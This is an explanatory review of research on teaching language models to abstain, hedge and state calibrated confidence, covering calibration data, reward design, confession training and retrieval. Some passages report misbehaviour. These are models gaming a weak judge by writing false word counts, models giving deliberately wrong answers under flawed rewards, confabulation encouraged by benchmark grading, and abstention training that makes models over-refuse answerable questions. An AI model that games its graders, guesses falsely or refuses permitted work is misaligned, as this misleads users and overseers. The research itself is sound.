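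Liu and Cohan cite moderately encouraging evidence from five earlier studies, which they summarise as showing that expressing confidence in words rather than numbers helps users judge a model's credibility and makes people who work with AI more accurate. This comparison is limited evidence about the objection, since readers might do better with "probably" than with "70%" and still prefer an answer with neither.

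Readers' preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. Someone who asks for a date usually can't tell whether the answer is false, so they may like a confident answer just as much when it is wrong. A fair test would measure how often people accept false answers and reject true ones, with and without hedges, and record their preferences separately.

Readers also can't learn to interpret hedges unless the wording has a stable meaning. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the confidence behind a phrase often shifts from one kind of task to another. Someone who has learned how far to trust a model's "probably" on history questions could be misled by the same word in an answer about medicine.

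## Calibration data

Training could help a model abstain or hedge more accurately by connecting its internal confidence to the words it writes. A model can't learn this connection from ordinary text, because an "I don't know" on a web page reflects what the writer knew, not which questions the model can answer correctly. Developers therefore build calibration data, which pair questions with the stated confidence, hedge or abstention that suits a particular model's ability to answer them. Fine-tuning on these examples makes such replies more likely.

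### How to build a calibration dataset

A developer starts with questions and their correct answers, samples perhaps ten answers to each question from the model, and counts how many are right. The share of correct answers estimates how well the model knows the fact. The developer then writes a target, the reply the model should learn to give.

For example, a model asked ten times for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once. If asked ten times when a small museum opened, it might give the correct year, 1987, once and a different wrong year each other time. The table shows three kinds of target.

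| Kind of target | Right 9 times in 10 | Right once in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or abstain | "Canberra." | "I don't know." |
| Confidence as a number | "Canberra. Confidence: 90%." | "1974. Confidence: 10%." |
| Hedge | "It is very likely Canberra." | "Possibly 1974, but I'm not at all sure." |

The year 1974 is one of the model's own wrong answers. The developer could write the correct year, 1987, instead, but training the model on a fact it can hardly recall is also risky.

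The first kind of target needs a threshold, such as abstaining when fewer than half of the sampled answers are right. Small samples can mislabel questions. A model with a true success rate of 60% on a question should learn to answer it, but with ten samples there is a 17% chance that fewer than five are right and the question is labeled "I don't know". The chance is 40% with one sample and about 10% with 30.

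### The first experiments

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The training set had about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. They gave GPT-3 100 questions of each type and used its accuracy on that type as the confidence label for all 100, instead of sampling repeatedly. They acknowledge that this shortcut can give an easy question such as 10 × 10 a low confidence label, because GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit multiplication is generally low.

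They then tested the model on two new kinds of question. One kind had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and the other involved multiplication and division. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the fine-tuned model | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
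| Trained true-or-false verdict | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best method on the first set, but on the second it did no better than a constant estimate. GPT-3 also remained underconfident on the first set, where its median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21% in the training data. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the relevant information and only had to learn to express it.

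Kadavath and colleagues published P(IK), the trained prediction of whether a model will answer correctly, in the same year. It needs no threshold, because its labels record every sampled answer. The score also responded to information in the prompt, although they had trained it only on questions alone. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

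Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used a simpler method that later work often takes as its starting point. They sampled one answer per question from the model and compared it with the correct answer. The training target was always the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if not. They trained models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured average precision. This score is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but it also rises when the model gets more answers right.

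With R-Tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.4 on exam subjects absent from training, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. On unfamiliar kinds of factual question, it scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 without, but the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning (74.6 against 78.1). The R-Tuning models also refused 87–99% of questions that have no answer, such as questions about invented concepts. Ordinarily fine-tuned models refused at most 35%, even though their prompt explicitly allowed refusal.

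A variant of R-Tuning chose its labels without using correct answers. It measured how much ten sampled answers to each question varied and labelled the most variable half of the questions "unsure". This matched or beat the original in 8 of 12 comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* similarly derives its labels from variation in meaning. Such labels are easy to produce but, like semantic entropy itself, they miss errors that the model makes consistently.

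### Training on facts the model does not know

Ordinary fine-tuning data often contain facts the model has never learned, because the people or models that write the answers don't check what it knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that learning such facts makes a model more likely to get other facts wrong. They collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

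The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best accuracy on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. When half the facts in the dataset were unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. When all of them were unknown, accuracy on the facts the model had originally known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

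Test accuracy fell roughly linearly, by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the dataset that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned. Accuracy on unrelated questions also fell, though by less, so learning where unfamiliar places are could worsen answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

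Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer open models but found a different main cause. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real cities fell by 39 points after a million facts about city-like names, but by at most 4 after a million facts about random identifiers.

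Two intermediate kinds of name gave intermediate results. The table shows the loss after 10,000 new facts and how similar the model's representations of the new names were, before training, to those of real cities.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real cities |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
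| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that links the representation of each name to an answer. In simplified form, when the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Greece" as the answer for Milan changes by

learning rate × strength of the push towards "Greece" × overlap between "Bergadena" and "Milan"

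If enough such changes accumulate, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". A random identifier overlaps less with "Milan", so learning about it does less damage. Smith and colleagues proposed the same kind of interference to explain why small models recall fewer facts.

The experiment is strong evidence against habit as the main cause of forgetting, since both kinds of name gave the model equal practice in stating unfamiliar facts. But it counts only wrong answers to questions the model used to answer correctly, and habit may matter more for guesses on questions it could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data were answered. A model trained on confident answers to such examples will also answer confidently, while one trained on "I don't know" may learn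 to abstain.

Developers can prevent the damage by stopping training early, removing the unknown facts, or updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, updating only the attention layers kept accuracy on known facts at 93%, compared with 78% after normal fine-tuning, but the model learned only about 1% of the new facts.

To add new facts while losing fewer known ones, researchers used self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) instead changes the data, by aligning real instruction examples with what the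 base model already knows.

A dataset that excludes unknown facts can still include facts that the model recalls only some of the time. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, training on such facts gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts that the model always recalled. Leaving them out may therefore make a model worse at using what it partly knows.

### Teaching a model to hedge

In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) fine-tuned models on hedges based on the models' own confidence. The resulting hedges were well calibrated, especially in answers with a single claim. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) aimed for faithfulness rather than calibration. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and chose a hedge for each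 answer based on the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. The hedges ranged from "impossible" (up to 10%) through "possible" (40–55%) to "certain" (above 90%). Another model then worked the hedge into the sentence.

In the Australian example, each "Canberra" matches eight of the other nine answers, or 89%, so its hedge is "very likely". "Sydney" matches none, so its hedge is "impossible". The method doesn't check answers against the correct one, so a wrong year that the model gave nine times out of ten would also get "very likely".

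Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters initially scored 0.52–0.53 for faithfulness, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. Prompting them to hedge raised this to at most 0.59, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.71–0.79. In the 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning also lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points across three datasets.

The hedges can still mislead. On the trivia test, that model used "impossible" in 34% of its answers. A reader would take "It is impossible that this person directed the film" to mean that the person did not direct it, when the model only lacks information about who did. "I don't know" would be more accurate when confidence is that low. The largest declines in faithfulness came when the model's confidence was high but its wording was too cautious.

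### Labels that go out of date

The main difficulty with calibration data is that each label describes a model at one moment. If the next version of the model learns when the museum opened and gives the right year nine times in ten, the old target, "I don't know", would train it to withhold a fact it knows. The opposite happens when a developer reuses the data for a smaller model that doesn't know the capital of Australia. The target "Canberra" then trains the model on an unknown fact, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. In a related result, models fine-tuned on data from larger models gave more wrong answers to new questions (*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, 2024).

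Old labels still have some value, because many questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues provide some evidence of how well labels carry over between two models trained on different text, here called A and B. When they trained both to predict which questions B could answer, B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and A reached 0.846. For questions A could answer, both reached 0.863. But these models were the same size and had similar abilities, and labels from a much weaker model would probably fit a strong one far less well.

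Labels can go out of date during the training that uses them. Developers measure which questions the model can answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can leave it unable to answer some of them. A model might learn to call an answer certain and later be unable to produce it.

The usual solution is to keep the questions and correct answers but sample new responses from each new model. *KARL* (2026) calls this repeated probing a basic weakness of supervised training for abstention. Probing can take a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their facts, though Eikema and colleagues generated a smaller dataset in 15 hours, then trained for about two and a half hours on one GPU. Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because it grades the current model's answers.

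Another solution is to ask about things that no model could have learned. For *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) wrote questions that pair a real term with an invented one, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". They checked three search engines and a large training corpus to make sure the invented terms did not exist. The target answer explains the real term and describes the other as unknown. This answer suits any model, unless someone later gives the invented term a meaning or the dataset ends up in training text.

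A set of 800 fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B compared pairs that differed only in whether calibration examples replaced 13% of the ordinary data. With these examples, the median score on new invented terms rose by 25 to 26 points for Gemma but by only 0.2 to 1.2 points for Llama. Factual accuracy in biographies rose by less than one point in both. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by about 0.3 points, and safety scores fell by about 2 points in the base versions. The labels may last, but in these tests they did little to improve accuracy on ordinary facts.

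### Refusing too much

A model trained to abstain will also decline some questions it could have answered. Gekhman and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how many. When they took the half of their training data that the model didn't know and replaced the answers with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
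|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer everything | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Unknown facts relabelled "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

Fine-tuning on the relabelled data removed about 61% of the wrong answers and 16% of the correct ones. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a confidence score with an AUROC of about 0.82 would give the same trade-off. That is within the usual range of 0.70 to 0.85, so fine-tuning used the model's signal well, but there is no sign that it improved the signal much. The relabelled data also prevented the damage from long training, since accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

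*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies one reason for excessive refusals. A model may represent two questions in almost the same way even though it can answer only one of them. If it is trained to give a date when asked what year one museum opened, but "I don't know" when asked about another, it has little basis for distinguishing the questions and may learn to decline both. The paper proposes selecting training data based on the model's certainty as well as its correctness.

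A fair test of abstention training has to record which questions the model could answer correctly before training. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides test questions into those the original model answered correctly and those it did not, then checks whether the trained model still answers the first group and declines the second.

Other training can make the problem worse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

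### Sensing uncertainty or recognising rare names

Calibration data would be most valuable if they taught a model to use its own confidence on any subject. Some results suggest that this is possible. Eikema and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on one trivia dataset, and its faithfulness was nearly the same on two others (0.76 and 0.77, compared with 0.78 on the first). *Abstain-R1* (2026), which used reinforcement learning, reports that a small model became better at declining unanswerable questions about Carnatic music, a subject absent from its training.

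A model could achieve much of this with a cruder rule, such as hedging whenever a name is unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues tested for a similar shortcut in arithmetic by building a simple statistical model based only on the operation, the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. In this comparison, its Brier score on questions with several right answers was 0.297, hardly worse than GPT-3's 0.290. On multiplication and division it scored 0.177, clearly worse than GPT-3's 0.127. Surface features could therefore account for much of GPT-3's performance on the first test but not on the second.

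The study of invented terms is open to the same doubt. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel found that fine-tuning made it easier to distinguish real from invented terms using the models' activations, which they interpret as a richer signal of uncertainty. But it could equally be a sharper version of the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. As evidence of a wider skill, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel describe a biography of the singer Liam Payne in which an ordinary model and a specially trained one both wrongly called him an actor. The ordinary model went on to invent an acting career, while the specially trained one stopped. They chose that example from the pair of models with the largest difference in scores, and the average gain on biographies was very small.

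P(IK) is harder to explain by familiarity alone. The Idaho article raised the score by supplying the answer, although it also made the subject more familiar. In the comparison of models A and B, each gave higher average scores to questions only it could answer (0.46 and 0.48) than to questions only the other could answer (both 0.41). The gap is small, but a rule based only on how rare a name is in general would not produce it.

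A stricter test uses errors in which the subject is familiar and only the detail is wrong, such as naming the city where someone made their career as their birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates these errors, which draw on real associations, from errors about subjects that the model hardly knows. After training on errors about unfamiliar subjects, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. Training on errors based on real associations generalised poorly, and the model then refused only 23.5% of questions about unfamiliar subjects. According to the paper, this is because the models' activations form a distinct cluster for unfamiliar subjects, while those for errors based on real associations vary too much to provide a consistent pattern to learn.

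## Scoring and rewards that make honesty pay

A developer can teach a model to say "I don't know" and then undo that training by rewarding accuracy alone. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from a guess and none from abstaining. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even when the model picks a birthday at random and has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer, and argue that this is why confabulation persists after post-training.

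### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards to see how common this kind of grading is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". GPQA, a set of hard science questions, is multiple choice and doesn't include "I don't know" as an option. On SWE-bench, where models repair software, admitting failure scores the same as submitting a broken repair.

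The tenth test, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. An invented answer can therefore score higher than an honest admission of not knowing.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

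The survey is small and dates from mid-2025, and one of its four leaderboards has not been updated since that year. It shows the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Some newer leaderboards, such as AA-Omniscience, penalise wrong answers.

### Stating a threshold

Exams for people have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in existing benchmarks, and telling the model the rule as part of each question. The examiner picks a threshold *t*, the confidence above which the model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then

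*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | 0 | Answer |

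If the threshold is 0, wrong answers carry no penalty and the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for abstaining exactly when confidence is below the stated threshold. Unlike ordinary calibration, it doesn't require the model to report its confidence as a number.

They tested the proposal with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a remedy for confabulation in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rule, the remedy lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

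With a stated penalty of one point for wrong answers, GPT-5 scored 0.18 without the remedy and 0.30 with it. The remedy also helped all four models when the stated penalty was zero, but the researchers had changed it for that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Stating the penalty was not enough to produce good judgement. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

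A stated rule also makes comparisons between models fairer. In a separate run without a stated rule, o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and GPT-5-mini only 16.0%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on 63%. When told to guess freely, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and scored 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A model that behaves well when the threshold is explicit may still guess too often in ordinary conversation, where it has to infer how much an error would matter.

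### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

The same scoring can serve as a reward in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. It used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. For each question, the model generates a group of answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

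Abstentions score above the group average and become more common when all the other answers are wrong, but score below it and become rarer when most answers are correct. The comparison always uses the current model's answers, so no labels go out of date. When the researchers added labels from a test of what the model knew before training, the result got slightly worse, which they attribute to the fact that what the model knew had since changed.

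They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B answering without retrieval.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy only | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels) | 20% | 34% | 47% |
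| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% |

Training for accuracy alone eliminated abstention, which is direct evidence for the incentive argument. Compared with the released model, TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and lost about one correct answer per 100 questions. It gave about six fewer correct answers per 100 than accuracy-only training, so honesty did reduce accuracy. Of the answers TruthRL gave, 40% were still wrong.

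The gains held outside the training set. On the three other sets, wrong answers fell from 56% to 22% of all questions, and accuracy fell slightly, from 29.5% to 28.4%. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, while the R-Tuning model declined to answer 91% of the problems. Accuracy fell more for Qwen2.5 7B, from an average of 22.7% to 18.6% on the four factual sets.

The method depends on accurate grading. When the researchers replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on nearly every question and its accuracy on CRAG dropped to zero. This is probably because the checker marks correct answers wrong when their wording differs from the answer key, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

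The comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that a model that gives fewer wrong answers after such training isn't necessarily better at detecting its own errors.

### Proper scoring rules

A fixed penalty teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold. To teach it to state its confidence as a number, a developer needs a reward that is highest when that number matches the model's actual confidence. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is one example.

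Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with a point for correctness. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model states confidence *q*, its reward is

- 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer
- −*q*² for a wrong answer

Suppose the answer's true probability of being correct is *p*. The expected reward is

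*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is a penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Honesty therefore gives the highest expected reward, *p*². For example, a model that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, 0.27 if it states 90%, and 0.20 if it states 20%.

Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also raises its expected score by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. An honest model's expected score is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

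This reward can be derived from threshold scoring. Imagine a model that is scored at every threshold *t* between 0 and 1, and answers whenever *t* is below its confidence *q*. Multiplying each score by 1 − *t* keeps the penalties finite, so that a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. Adding up the scores for all thresholds from 0 to *q* gives *q* − *q*²/2 for a correct answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives the RLCR reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that giving more weight to some thresholds produces other valid rewards.

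### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A proper scoring rule on its own is a poor training reward. Without the added point for a correct answer, an honest model's expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that its answer is correct. This is highest when *p* is 0 or 1, so the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

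Adding a point for correctness doesn't always prevent this. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalises confident errors without limit. Tan and colleagues calculate that when it is combined with one point for correctness, a model less than about 65% sure of its answer scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Doubling the weight of the Brier score has the same effect when the model is less than 50% sure. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards on questions with source passages, some of which they had removed. The table gives the model's accuracy by difficulty.

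| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double-weight Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The two flawed rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, where a low chance of success makes a deliberate error most rewarding. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems but made little difference on another. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they used the logarithmic score on similar questions with passages. The harm from a flawed reward may therefore not show up in every test.

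*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, guards against this. It combines a Brier penalty with the option to abstain, and caps the reward for a wrong answer at −1, however low the confidence.

### Results of calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is in percentage points.

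| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 |
| Same model, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 42 |
| Same model, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 7 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 24 |
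| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Calibration also improved on the other datasets, but an average gap of 21 points is still large. On unfamiliar subjects, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

The gain in discrimination was smaller. On HotpotQA, RLCR's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the token probabilities of the model rewarded only for correctness. Training mainly taught the model to express its confidence on a sensible scale, using a signal about as good as the one already available. On the other datasets, RLCR's AUROC was higher than any alternative's but still slightly below the 0.70–0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions.

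Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 points. When the model rewarded only for correctness also wrote the analysis, its error fell just from 37 to 34, so the reward mattered much more than the analysis.

Training on mathematics gave more mixed results. Calibration error fell from 26 to 10 points on mathematics and from 49 to 25 on other subjects, but accuracy on the other subjects was slightly lower than with ordinary training (50.9% vs. 52.5%). A version first trained on 500 written analyses was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

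### One model for every threshold

A law firm and a brainstorming session need different confidence thresholds, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. Wu and colleagues had earlier put a threshold in each training prompt and penalised errors accordingly, but the model behaved almost the same whatever the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards after subtracting their average.

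Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong answers and half are abstentions. With a threshold of 50%, the rewards are −1 and 0, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1. With a threshold of 90%, the rewards are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again −1 and +1, and the model can't learn from the size of the penalty. Some of the difference is preserved only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups contained all three.

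He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties at high thresholds then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at those thresholds without changing when answering is worthwhile. They used this method, called RLEC, to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and HotpotQA, and tested the models on eight sets of questions.

As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still 9 points below the highest target. When told to answer everything, it was about as accurate as a model trained only for correctness (46.6% compared with 47.1%). On competition mathematics, raising the target reduced wrong answers much faster than right ones.

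Obscure facts were much harder. The next table gives the 30-billion-parameter model's scores, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%. At a target of *t*, a correct answer adds 1 − *t* to the score and a wrong one subtracts *t*. A model that always abstained would score 0. For RLCR, the researchers kept an answer only if its stated confidence reached the target.

| Questions | Correctness only | RLCR | RLEC |
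|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight sets | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| MATH-500 | 0.329 | 0.360 | 0.353 |
| AA-Omniscience | −0.198 | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |

On both sets of short factual questions, every method did worse than a model that never answers. RLEC lost fewer points on SimpleQA Verified than the others because it abstained more, but the answers it did give were hardly more reliable. Judging by the published shortfalls, only about 9% of them were correct on average, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer everything. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which limits how much confidence control can help. The training data also contained no questions of this kind, so training on obscure facts might work better. So far, the evidence that these rewards generalise is much stronger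 for reasoning and for questions with source passages than for facts recalled from memory.

### Training models to confess

Confession training leaves the reward for the answer unchanged and adds a separate report. After answering, the model lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. Another language model judges the report and rewards it only for honesty. Admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has no incentive to hide the cheating.

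Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the confession method in 2025. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment with it, in which a model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence and was graded by a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting violations. The confessions, graded by the same judge, still became more accurate until they were nearly always right, since even a weak judge can confirm a violation once a confession points it out.

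According to Yona and colleagues, this honesty about deliberate violations did not carry over to confabulation. Barak and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Their models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally, because a model can easily provide evidence of deliberate wrongdoing but may have no evidence that it invented a birthday. Yona and colleagues conclude more broadly that models may lack a general internal signal that a statement is false.

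The judge may be another obstacle. It works without access to the correct answers, which makes the method easy to apply to many tasks. It can check a sentence's word count, but it can't confirm an obscure date unless it already has that information.

### What developers disclose

The published methods don't show how companies lowered the confabulation rates of their own products. Researchers at Meta helped develop TruthRL, and researchers at ByteDance developed RLEC. Both teams released their code and described their rewards in full, but they trained openly available models. OpenAI's researchers say they could add confessions to the training of its products and want to test them at a larger scale, but this plan doesn't explain how any released model was made.

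In OpenAI's 2025 article on why models hallucinate, Kalai and colleagues say that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when it reasons, and that OpenAI's latest models have lower hallucination rates. They don't name a training method responsible for either improvement. The AA-Omniscience results also can't show whether a penalty for wrong answers, a calibration reward or something else lowered the rates of Google's models.

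## Retrieval and what it leaves unsolved

Rewards for honesty can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know what year a small museum opened, but they can't supply the year. Retrieval can supply it by having software fetch documents, such as the museum's website, and place them in the model's input before it answers. Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave the method its usual name, often shortened to RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system turned each question into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), found the Wikipedia passages with the most similar vectors, and gave them to a language model along with the question. When they swapped in a copy of Wikipedia from a different year, most of the system's answers about world leaders changed to match, without any retraining.

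### From question to cited answer

Most current systems search the web instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The table shows an example of an error at each step as such a system answers the museum question.

| Step | What happens | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the question into search terms | The terms also fit another museum with a similar name |
| Search | A search engine returns a ranked list of pages | The right page is missing or ranks too low |
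| Selection | The software keeps a few pages or passages | It keeps an outdated page, or drops the passage with the date |
| Reading | The model looks for the answer in the text | It takes the year the building was finished for the year the museum opened |
| Cited answer | The model writes a reply and links it to sources | It adds a founder's name that the linked page doesn't contain |

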